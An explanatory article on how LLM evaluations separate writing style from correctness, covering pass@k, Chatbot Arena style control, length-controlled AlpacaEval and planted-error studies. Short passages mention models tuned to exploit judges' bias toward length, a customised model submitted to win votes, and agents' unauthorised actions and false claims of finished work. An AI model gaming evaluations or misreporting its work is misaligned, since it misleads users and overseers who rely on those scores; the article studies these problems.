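# Writing style and technical reliability in language models

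## What writing style and reliability mean, and three ways to separate them

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that generate text, including working code, in reply to a written request (a prompt). Writing style is how a model's answers are written, and technical reliability is how often they are correct. Either can change without the other. Many of the scores that developers use to compare and train models depend on people's impressions of an answer, so it matters how well anyone can distinguish style from reliability.

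Suppose a user asks two models to write a Python function that decides whether a year is a leap year in the Gregorian calendar, an exercise that a beginner's programming course might set. Answer A opens with a heading and a friendly sentence about why calendars need leap years, gives the code below, and ends with a bulleted list of sample results (2024 is a leap year, 2023 is not).

```python
def is_leap_year(year: int) -> bool:
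    """Return True if the given year is a leap year, otherwise False."""
    # Leap years occur every four years, so we check
    # whether the year divides evenly by 4.
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Answer B is two lines long, with no explanation at all.

```python
def leap(y):
    return y % 4 == 0 and (y % 100 != 0 or y % 400 == 0)
```

The percent sign gives the remainder after a division, so `year % 4 == 0` means that 4 divides the year exactly. Answer A is wrong because it returns True for 1900. A century year is a leap year only if 400 divides it, so 2000 was a leap year but 1900 was not. Answer B gets every year right. The two functions agree on every year from 1901 to 2099, so someone who tests a few birth years will not notice the mistake.

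Style is how a text is written: its length, formatting, tone and wording and, in code, the amount and kind of comments (notes for human readers, which the computer skips). A program can count much of this. Prose quality is how clear and readable people find a text, apart from whether it is true. Readers judge this differently. A beginner may find Answer A clearer, while a working programmer may prefer Answer B because there is nothing to skim past. Technical reliability is how often a model's answers, code or reports are correct. A single function is either right or wrong, but a model that writes a correct leap-year function in seven out of ten attempts is 70% reliable at that task.

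Style and content can overlap. The comment in Answer A, for example, is part of its style, but it also contains a false statement about the calendar.

### Measuring correctness and measuring preference

The simplest way to measure reliability is to ask questions with known answers and count the correct responses, as multiple-choice exams do. Code is harder to mark because a correct program can take many forms. A teaching program from Princeton University writes the leap-year rule five times with different brackets, and all five versions give the same results. A word-for-word comparison with a single reference solution would mark most of them wrong. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued for judging a program by what it does. Their method runs the program against unit tests and counts it as correct if it passes them all. Each test supplies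 an input and compares the output with the expected one. Their problem set, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of programming problems that a model's first solution solves, with tests as the arbiter. Since a model can write something different on every attempt, evaluators often draw *n* solutions to each problem and count the *c* that pass. The general formula estimates the chance that at least one of *k* solutions works:

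pass@k = the average over all problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* solutions out of *n*, so the fraction is the chance that every pick is wrong. With *k* = 1, the formula simplifies to *c*/*n*. If seven out of ten leap-year functions are correct, pass@1 on that problem is 0.7 and pass@2 is 1 − 3/45, or about 0.93. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for someone who will read only the first answer.

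A test score can miss errors that the tests don't cover. Answer A passes if the test years are 2000, 2023 and 2024. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) criticized HumanEval for this problem, and its larger set of tests lowered nearly every score. Tests also ignore style, so deleting all the comments from Answer A wouldn't change its result. This helps separate style from reliability, though *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) counts it as a shortcoming because readability, maintainability and consistent style matter to anyone who works with the code later.

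Most requests have no unit tests, and some, such as a request for a letter of condolence, can't have them. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that for many complex tasks a definitive right answer is hard or even impossible to establish. The common substitute is the preference vote, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, collects these votes in bulk. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the left or right answer, declares a tie or rejects both. The site then reveals the models' names. Chiang and colleagues chose votes over marks because getting a large crowd to apply one marking scheme is difficult, whereas a comparison only requires looking at two texts.

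Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, model a vote as a comparison of perceived quality, which depends on the answer, the task and how closely the voter looks. A voter who never thinks of the year 1900 sees no flaw in Answer A, which includes an explanation while Answer B does not. That voter can honestly prefer A even though its function is wrong.

### How a taste passes from voters into a model

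Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use automated judges instead, which are language models that grade or compare the outputs of other models. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a revision of AlpacaEval, a test in which the judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. In the original test, the score is the average probability that the judge prefers the model's answer. Its designers randomised the order of the two answers so that neither benefited from coming first. They did not correct for length or style, reasoning that people had shown similar preferences on the same data.

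A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that scores the answer. Developers train it on preference votes, adjusting it until the answers that voters chose tend to outscore the ones they rejected. This adjustment relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns pairwise votes into strength scores. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on the subject, the reward model's score reflects helpfulness and honesty, but also tone, format, length, and even the interface the annotator used.

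Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people, or a reward model standing in for them, prefer. In the version with a reward model, developers gather votes on pairs of answers and fit the reward model to them. They then have the language model write many answers and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. No step requires checking whether an answer is true. The chosen answer in a pair is often just better than its rival, as Lambert stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and both may be wrong.

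Training can turn voters' mild preference for a style into a near-constant habit in a model. Suppose that voters who face two equally correct answers pick the one with headings and bullet points 62% of the time. A reward model that learns this preference will score the formatted answer about 0.5 higher. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard result that the best possible outcome of training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the model starts out writing the two versions equally often, then with β = 1 it ends up writing the formatted version 62% of the time, as often as the voters pick it. With β = 0.1, the odds in favor of the formatted version are e^5 to 1, or about 148 to 1. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates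 the formula.

Lambert suggests that longer answers can feel more thorough, more helpful or even more trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly. RLHF optimizes for the average preference of many such people, so it tends to make models wordier.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

There are at least three questions about whether style and reliability can be separated, one about a table of scores, one about a person reading, and one about a model in training.

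An analyst with thousands of votes can estimate how much of an advantage length and formatting give an answer, and subtract it from the score. Dubois and colleagues aim to estimate what the preference would be if both answers had the same length. Suppose Answer A wins 60% of its votes against Answer B, and the analyst attributes A's whole lead to polish. The correction then makes the two answers level. This is fairer than the original score, but it still doesn't put B's correct function ahead, because hardly any voter noticed A's problem with 1900, and no calculation on their votes can recover what they missed. The correction also comes too late for people who voted for A and pasted it into their programs.

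*Can a reader discount style when judging correctness?* This depends on what the reader knows. A programmer who remembers the century rule will reject Answer A in seconds, despite its headings. Someone who doesn't remember it has to rely on other cues, the most visible of which is polish. Asking people to mark correctness separately from presentation may help less than it seems to. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a known weakness of marking against a list of criteria, the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression affects the marks for individual criteria. A reader can instead settle the matter by running both functions on 1900, which requires no statistics and works even if every other voter on the site got it wrong.

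*Can training change a model's style without changing its reliability, or the reverse?* For a finished text, the answer is plainly yes. An editor can cut Answer A to two lines and it will still be wrong, or add a heading, a docstring (the description in triple quotes at the top of a function) and a cheerful introduction to Answer B and it will still be right. But a model produces both the code and the wording, so training it to change one may also affect the other. A model might get the leap-year rule right because it first writes a sentence about century years and then turns that sentence into code. Training it to be brief may remove that sentence, and the correct code with it. In mathematics and programming, developers can also reward a model solely for passing tests. That doesn't reward helpful comments or legibility (how easily a reader can check whether a piece of reasoning is correct),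 so the model may or may not come to write correct code that is hard to read. Only experiments on actual models can show whether these effects occur.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A leaderboard could correct perfectly for formatting even if every voter were still swayed by it. Even if polish stopped influencing readers, it might still be impossible to make some model terser without making it worse.

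### Confounding

Confounding complicates all three ways of separating style from reliability. It occurs when two possible causes vary together, so an observer cannot tell which one produced an effect. For example, longer answers may win votes because they are longer or because they say more.

An analyst could lengthen Answer B by adding a sentence explaining that 1900 was not a leap year but 2000 was, or by repeating the same function three times. Only the first adds information, but an analyst who records only the word count will treat both as the same kind of change. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tries to separate these changes by splitting the quality of an answer into "desirability", which covers things like correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information in the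 answer, which normally grows with length. Length bias in the strict sense is a judge's tendency to prefer the longer answer more than its content warrants, and it is difficult to measure because the analyst has to work out how much preference the content warrants.

This means that correcting a score for length can go too far and penalise a model for being informative. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this limitation of their own correction in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. A model that writes out its reasoning step by step may produce an answer that is both longer and better, and the votes alone are not enough to tell how much of its success is due to length and how much to quality. It also means that readers are not always foolish to rely on polish. If careful-looking answers are right more often, then looking careful is weak evidence of being right, and it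 misleads readers only in cases like Answer A.

Features of style also vary with one another. Lamparth and colleagues argue that if developers stop a reward model from favouring length, training may push the language model towards another feature that correlates with length in the votes, such as a confident tone. Researchers can separate style from reliability by changing only the style of an answer while keeping its content fixed, or by planting an error while keeping the style fixed.

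## Chatbot Arena: removing length and formatting from votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena ask whatever they like and each model answers in its usual style, so the people who run the site have to estimate the effect of style from the votes afterwards and correct for it. They call this style control. The site opened in 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research group, and then became a company called LMArena, now Arena. Its publications appear under all three names.

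### How votes become ratings

Arena calls each anonymous comparison a battle. Visitors can also compare two models they choose by name, but those votes do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. After voting, a visitor can continue the conversation with a new pair of models, both of which receive the winning answer as context. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, about 70% of votes were the first in their conversation.

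Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters that discard votes from conversations in which the visitor asks a model who it is, from surplus copies of very common prompts, and from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

The Bradley–Terry model turns the remaining votes into ratings. It gives each language model a strength, written β, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

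P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

If A and B have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A's strength is 0.4 higher, A should win about 60% of the votes. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A's odds are e^(βA − βB), which is about 1.5 to 1 in this example.

Logistic regression estimates β for all the models at once, adjusting the values until the predicted chances fit the recorded votes as closely as possible. Two models that were never paired with each other still get comparable ratings if they were paired with some of the same opponents. Only differences in strength affect the predictions, so the analysts fix one model's rating at an arbitrary value and measure the others from there. By convention, they also scale the ratings so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, which makes one unit of β equal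 to about 174 points.

### Adding style to the formula

*Does style matter?*, an August 2024 LMSYS post by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, introduced the correction. The three analysts began by asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high on the leaderboard, and why Anthropic's Claude ranked lower than its users' experience suggested. They suspected that style was the reason. They measured each answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and counted its headers, lists and bold passages, which models write in a simple markup called Markdown and the site displays as formatting.

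A plain difference in tokens would be a poor measure. Twenty extra tokens hardly change a 500-token answer, but they double a 20-token one. The analysts therefore divide the difference between the two answers by their sum:

d = (fA − fB) / (fA + fB)

Here *f* is the count of one feature, such as tokens. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, d is about 0.02, and for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is about 0.33. d cannot exceed 1. In the leap-year example, Answer A has one heading and Answer B has none, so d for headings is 1, and it would still be 1 if Answer A had twenty headings.

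The analysts then rescale d so that one unit equals one standard deviation, a measure of how much d typically varies from battle to battle. *RSI Arena* (2026), a study that applies the same method to its own human votes, confirms that the Arena's published coefficients refer to these rescaled values. With z for the rescaled difference and γ for the coefficient of each feature, the full formula is

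P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The program estimates every β and every γ together. It can separate them because the length of a model's answers varies. If models tend to win more often in battles where they write more than usual, the fit attributes part of their success to length. Each model's β then predicts how it would do against an opponent whose answers matched its own on all four counts.

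*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method and reports a length coefficient of 0.2381, which appears to be the latest that the Arena's analysts have tabulated. At that value, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival has 1.27 times the odds of winning (e^0.2381 ≈ 1.27). In an otherwise even match, it would win about 56% of the time, and an answer two standard deviations longer would win about 62%.

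The standard deviation here refers to proportional length. If it were 0.3, for example, a 130-token answer would be one standard deviation longer than a 70-token answer, and so would a 1,300-token answer compared with a 700-token one.

An advantage of 56% to 44% is worth about 41 rating points. Only 63 points separate first place from tenth in the sample ratings included with *Arena-Rank*, the software behind LMArena's leaderboard, which are based on votes released in July 2025. A model that regularly wrote one standard deviation more than its rivals could therefore gain several places.

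| Feature | 2024, formatting only | 2024, length and formatting | 2025, with emoji and tone added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | not included | 0.249 | 0.2381 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.0201 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.0290 |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.0135 |

Length has by far the strongest effect of the four. When the analysts left it out, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, because answers with lists tend to be long and the coefficient then included some of the effect of length. Other qualities that the analysts did not measure can distort the results in the same way. If long answers are also more accurate, for example, the length coefficient will include part of the voters' preference for accuracy.

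### Which models rose and fell

The 2024 correction resolved both puzzles. These are some of the changes LMSYS published for all prompts and for a harder subset. Models can share a rank if their ratings are too close to distinguish.

| Model | Rank on all prompts | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
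| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o stayed first on both lists. LMSYS also named Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B among those that rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

Claude 3 Opus rose mostly because of the correction for formatting, which on its own lifted it from 16th to 8th. Correcting for length alone lifted it only to 14th. It had apparently been losing votes because of its plain layout. The two models that fell furthest are both small versions of larger ones, which fits the idea that style had been making up for weaker content. The ranks aren't proof of this, since the models would also have fallen if their longer answers had really been more useful and the correction had removed the credit for that.

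### Emoji, tone and Llama 4 Maverick

By early 2025 many models had become chattier and more enthusiastic. Chen, Chiang and their colleagues wanted to know whether this style also won votes, so they added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers to the formula. To measure tone, they had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sort each chatbot's side of a conversation into one of five classes from "very negative" to "very positive", ignoring what the user had written.

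Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers did better than expected, beating neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to prompts like "Roast me", where the user wants to be insulted.

These win rates overstate the effect of tone, because cheerful answers may also be longer or come from better models. In the full regression, the largest tone coefficient in magnitude is −0.0428, for negative answers, which is less than a fifth the size of the coefficient for length. The coefficient for very positive answers is 0.0285. It rises to 0.0419 without controls for length and formatting, so part of voters' apparent preference for enthusiasm was a preference for long, formatted answers. The coefficient for emoji is slightly negative and close to zero.

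Correcting for tone and emoji as well lowered the rankings of xAI's Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised the ranking of the more restrained Claude 3.7.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, Arena visitors had been voting on a different, experimental version that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. In an April 2025 statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the Arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. The Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version as a separate entry.

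Voters liked the customised version. It ranks ninth, 57 points behind the leader, in the sample ratings that accompany LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which do not correct for style. Llama 4 Maverick did much worse on Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, a rival leaderboard. In September 2025 it ranked last of 13 models there, or second to last after a style correction. SEAL Showdown had different voters and competing models, so the two rankings are only loosely comparable.

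Style control would have lowered the experimental version's score somewhat, but it could not have stopped people from reading one model's score as another's. Arena changed its rules to address this. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a developer that wants an early score for an unreleased model to confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one the public will get. Arena removes the score if the two differ. Developers may still test several unreleased variants anonymously and see the results privately. They can therefore choose the variant voters liked best and keep its score, as long as they release it unchanged.

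### What the leaderboard does now

Style control has been the default view since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. Arena publishes its text, vision (image input), web search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Its leaderboards for code and for generated images and video have only one version.

Arena made an exception for search in August 2025. It noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it made the plain Bradley–Terry ratings the default for search while it studied the difference. A style coefficient estimated from one kind of request and one group of voters may not apply to others.

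Arena has since used the same technique for biases unrelated to writing. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles, and in May it started counting those votes. They favored the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

LMArena charted newer coefficients up to July 2025 and described them as "fairly stable". They can vary elsewhere, as in *RSI Arena*, where the length coefficient was 0.169 in one round of voting and 0.394 in another. Those values would raise a longer response's chance of winning an otherwise even match to 54% and 60% respectively. Both estimates are rough, and their margins of error include Chatbot Arena's 2024 value of 0.249.

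### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, estimates how style affects its own users' votes. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application that occasionally interrupts a conversation to ask the user to compare two answers, one from the model they have been talking to and one from another model selected at random, with both names hidden. The users are mostly casual, and about 60% have voted three times or fewer. Only 12.4% of their prompts involve coding, compared with about 26% on the Arena in mid-2025.

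Showdown also adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry model, but its terms are different. They are the plain difference in token count and the differences in number of Markdown elements and loading time. In the raw votes, answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

The full correction moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the wordiest models, from first place to fourth, and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. OpenAI's o3 often answered without Markdown. Correcting for formatting alone moved it from ninth to fifth, but also correcting for length and loading time returned it to ninth.

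The oddest result was that users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they unconsciously take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. They may sometimes be right, since some Claude models have a "thinking" version that works through a problem before answering, and these versions beat the ordinary ones in direct comparisons on difficult prompts. Yet correcting for loading time alone dropped the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If an answer is better because of what the model did during the delay, correcting for the delay may also remove some of that improvement from the model's score.

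### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

In AlpacaEval, the votes come from an automated judge. Dubois and colleagues predict its preference from three things: which model wrote the answer, how much longer the answer is than the baseline model's, and how hard the prompt is for the baseline. The length term flattens out for large differences because they assume that the thousandth extra word matters less than the tenth. They fit the formula to the judge's existing verdicts. Then they set the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and average the predictions over all the prompts. They estimate a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas the Arena uses one for all models.

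They tested the correction by asking models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The same version of GPT-4 scored 22.9% with the concise instruction and 64.3% with the detailed one. After the correction, the scores were 41.9% and 51.6%, which narrowed the gap from 41.4 percentage points to 9.7. The remaining gap may be leftover bias, or the concise answers may have left out something useful.

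The correction also brought AlpacaEval closer to the Arena. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 would mean an identical order. This happened before the Arena introduced style control, so the human votes still reflected a preference for long answers. The models that lost most were open ones trained with RLHF, and Dubois and colleagues plausibly suggest that their developers may have learned to exploit the judge's bias toward long answers. Removing that advantage would bring the judge's rankings closer to people's even if people also prefer long answers. It does not make the judge better at spotting errors, and Dubois and colleagues warn that Arena voters may pay more attention to surface features than to factual accuracy.

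AlpacaEval now ranks models by the corrected score. As *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) points out, the correction adjusts a model's overall win rate but does not change any individual verdict. Some close rankings also depend on the analyst's choice of judge and length-control method.

### When the correction removes quality

All of these corrections subtract the preference associated with length. Suppose a model's answers are typically one standard deviation longer than its rivals', and it wins 60% of its battles. Subtracting the Arena's length coefficient of 0.2381 lowers its win rate to about 54%. This is fair if the extra words were padding, but if they were worked examples that helped people, the model loses credit for being useful.

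Hu and colleagues provide a way to check this for AlpacaEval. They had people compare three versions of GPT-4's answers (concise, detailed and quality-enhanced) with both AlpacaEval's usual reference answers and references similar in length to the answer being tested. The votes from the length-matched comparisons come close to measuring directly what length control tries to calculate.

| GPT-4's answers | People, usual opponent | Judge, length-controlled | People, opponent of similar length |
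|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Quality-enhanced | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

For the detailed answers, the length-controlled win rate was within two percentage points of the win rate from people who saw answers of similar length. For the quality-enhanced answers, it was more than nine points too low, which turned a clear win into a narrow loss. The opponents' texts differ between the two sets, so the comparison isn't exact. Even so, length control seems to have removed the effect of quality differences that people could still see when the answers were similar in length. Hu and colleagues propose matching the lengths before the judge compares the answers, so the effect of length doesn't need to be estimated. With matched references, the judge's win rates were within about one point of the human ones.

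The Arena has no such check, as its analysts acknowledge. LMSYS describes style control as a first step and the analysis as "still observational", meaning that nobody assigned the lengths at random. It hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. Chen, Chiang and their colleagues give the same warning about tone, since cheerful answers might also be better ones, and Scale AI acknowledges that its style effects may reflect something it did not measure. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies style control to Compar:IA, a French counterpart of the Arena, cautions against reading a corrected rating as "pure skill". The rating reflects whatever preference remains after adjusting for the features the analyst included.

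Liu (2026) tried to get around the problem by looking at evenly matched models. Liu predicted the winners of about 98,000 Arena battles from 11 style features, without using the answers' content. Given a random win and a random loss, the formula scored the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among models with nearly equal overall win rates, the figure fell to 58.5%, still better than the 53% achieved by using only the models' identities. Liu concludes that formatting decides which of the top models wins.

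That goes too far, because a figure of 58.5% leaves most of the outcome unexplained, and two equally strong models can still write answers of different quality to a particular prompt. The longer answer may have won because it was better. In Liu's close match-ups, the coefficient for word count also fell by 76%, because much of the apparent effect of length had come from stronger models writing more. The Arena's formula accounts for this by giving each model its own strength, but it can't account for differences in quality between a model's individual answers.

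### A corrected vote is still a vote

A style-corrected rating does not measure correctness, because the only outcome in the formula is which answer the visitor chose. The correction should bring the ratings closer to a ranking by accuracy if style is unrelated to correctness, but it could move them further away if more careful models also write longer answers. Measuring how well voters notice mistakes requires experiments that vary style and errors independently.

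Arena has begun to collect other evidence of reliability. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on tasks they carry out with tools, using votes as well as signals such as retries and users' expressions of disapproval. In October 2026 Arena added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished work. These signals also need correcting. Until October, the count of failed commands relied on simple rules that sometimes counted a correct test or an empty search as a failure. Arena now has a language model judge what each command was for and whether it went wrong.

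## Answers with planted errors and lengthened explanations

Researchers can avoid much of the confounding in Arena votes by producing pairs of answers that differ only in length, or only in whether they contain a false statement. Experiments only approximate this. For example, a language model that shortens an answer usually drops some of its content too.

### Factual errors against short or ungrammatical answers

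*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) used GPT-4 to write six versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, such as how best to deal with stress. One version was correct. Three others contained, respectively, one minor factual error, several minor errors and several major errors. The last two were factually correct but imitated learners of English, one with misspelled words and the other with grammatical mistakes. GPT-4 wrote each version in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50, which made 12 kinds of answer. Wu and Aji reviewed all the answers by hand and edited those in which GPT-4 had not made the requested mistakes.

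Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major errors were hard to miss. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji paired every kind of answer with every other, in both orders, for a total of 5,280 comparisons. They hired 377 crowd workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and made them wait 20 seconds before submitting a verdict. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons. They qualified as experts by holding at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, not by specializing in the subject of the question. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1 served as automated judges.

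The verdicts were converted into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess. Each kind of answer starts at about 1,000 points. When one kind beats another, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move if the result was unexpected. As on the Arena, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The answers in this table are about 100 words long unless marked short.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
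|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 | 1265 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 | 1126 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

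Crowd workers rated the long answer with several major errors above the short correct one and level with the ungrammatical but correct one. Their ratings imply that the long answer would win about 58% of votes against the short one, with ties counted as half. Experts would instead choose the short correct answer over the one with major errors about 69% of the time, and the ungrammatical answer over it about 78% of the time.

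Wu and Aji's main finding is that answers with factual errors were rated above answers that were short or ungrammatical. This describes the crowd workers well but is only partly true of the other judges. GPT-4 and Claude-1 ranked the short correct answer below the long one with several minor errors, but above the one with several major errors. Both ranked bad grammar as worse than major factual errors. In its written justifications, GPT-4 sometimes pointed out the false statements in a long answer and still chose it over the short correct one.

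No judge was best in every comparison. When the correct answer and the one with major errors were equally long and equally fluent, GPT-4 chose the correct one 97% of the time, compared with 88% for Claude-1, 83% for the experts and 59% for the crowd workers. When the correct answer had grammatical mistakes, GPT-4 chose it only 37% of the time, the lowest rate of the four, while the experts still chose it 78% of the time.

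Some of the preference for long answers was reasonable. A 50-word answer contains less than a 100-word one, and the automated judges' instructions listed level of detail as a criterion. The experts' ratings are rough, since each kind of answer appeared in only about 33 of their comparisons. Crowd workers and experts hardly agreed on individual comparisons. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.08, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa between GPT-4 and Claude-1 was 0.51.

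### Separate ratings for accuracy and language

Wu and Aji attribute some of these results to asking for a single verdict, which leaves each judge to decide how much a false statement matters compared with a clumsy sentence. They propose asking for three verdicts, on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculating a separate Elo rating for each. They asked GPT-4 for each verdict in an independent request.

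| Answer | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy | GPT-4, language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1482 | 1200 | 1415 |
| Correct, short | 1096 | 1158 | 1199 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1206 | 993 | 1200 |
| Several major factual errors | 861 | 794 | 995 |
| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 771 | 1018 | 560 |

This worked well for GPT-4. In its accuracy ratings, the short correct answer rose far above the long one with several minor errors, and the ungrammatical answer overtook both long answers with several errors. GPT-4 had evidently already detected many of the mistakes but given them too little weight.

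The ratings are still not independent. The answer with major errors was written in fluent English, yet GPT-4 rated its language 420 points below that of the correct answer. The ungrammatical answer lost 182 points on accuracy, although it contained no planted factual errors. This looks like the halo effect that Yang and colleagues describe. Part of the loss on language may be fair, however, because advice to take up Floga is not very coherent, and Wu and Aji count coherence as part of language.

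Rating accuracy separately did not help the crowd workers, who gave the short correct answer 963 points for accuracy and the short answer with several major errors 955. Judges cannot mark down errors they have not noticed, even when asked about accuracy. The experts had less to gain from separate ratings because their accuracy ratings were close to their overall ones, which suggests that they were already putting accuracy first. In the title of their discussion of these results, Wu and Aji urge readers to stop using crowd-sourced annotators.

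### Longer explanations and people's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much people believed models' answers, rather than which answers they preferred. In the study, 301 people in the United States read questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Most participants did not know enough to check the answers themselves.

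A model's own confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, which users normally don't see. Steyvers and colleagues compared it with people's confidence using a measure called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, but people who read the models' usual explanations scored only about 0.59 or 0.60.

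In a second experiment, each answer could appear in any of nine versions. These combined three levels of stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. Depending on the model, the median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones.

People rightly believed a model less when it said it was unsure. They believed it more when it gave a short explanation than when it gave none, and more still when the explanation was long. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favored no real difference. Long explanations also contain more reasons, so this did not test word count alone. But if those reasons had been useful evidence, people's confidence should have risen more for correct answers than for incorrect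 ones.

The wording of an explanation also sometimes affected its content. GPT-3.5 had correctly answered a question about two colliding carts, but when it had to explain briefly why it was unsure, it ended by saying a different option was correct.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its real confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers where the two matched, such as answers containing "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. Calibration error in this table is the average gap between how confident people were and how often the model was right, so 0.264 means about 26 percentage points.

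| Model | Calibration error, usual explanations | Calibration error, matched wording | AUC, usual explanations | AUC, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence to get the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, which is still a clear improvement. UC Irvine, where the researchers work, said in its announcement (2025) that such tools can be trained to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty. The experiment involved no such training, and no participant used a model whose wording consistently tracked its confidence. People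 who used such a model might learn to rely more on its wording, or might find the model annoying.

Knowing when to doubt a model did not improve people's own answers. After rating each of the model's multiple-choice answers, participants chose an option themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matched wording left their accuracy unchanged because they had no better answer to replace one they distrusted.

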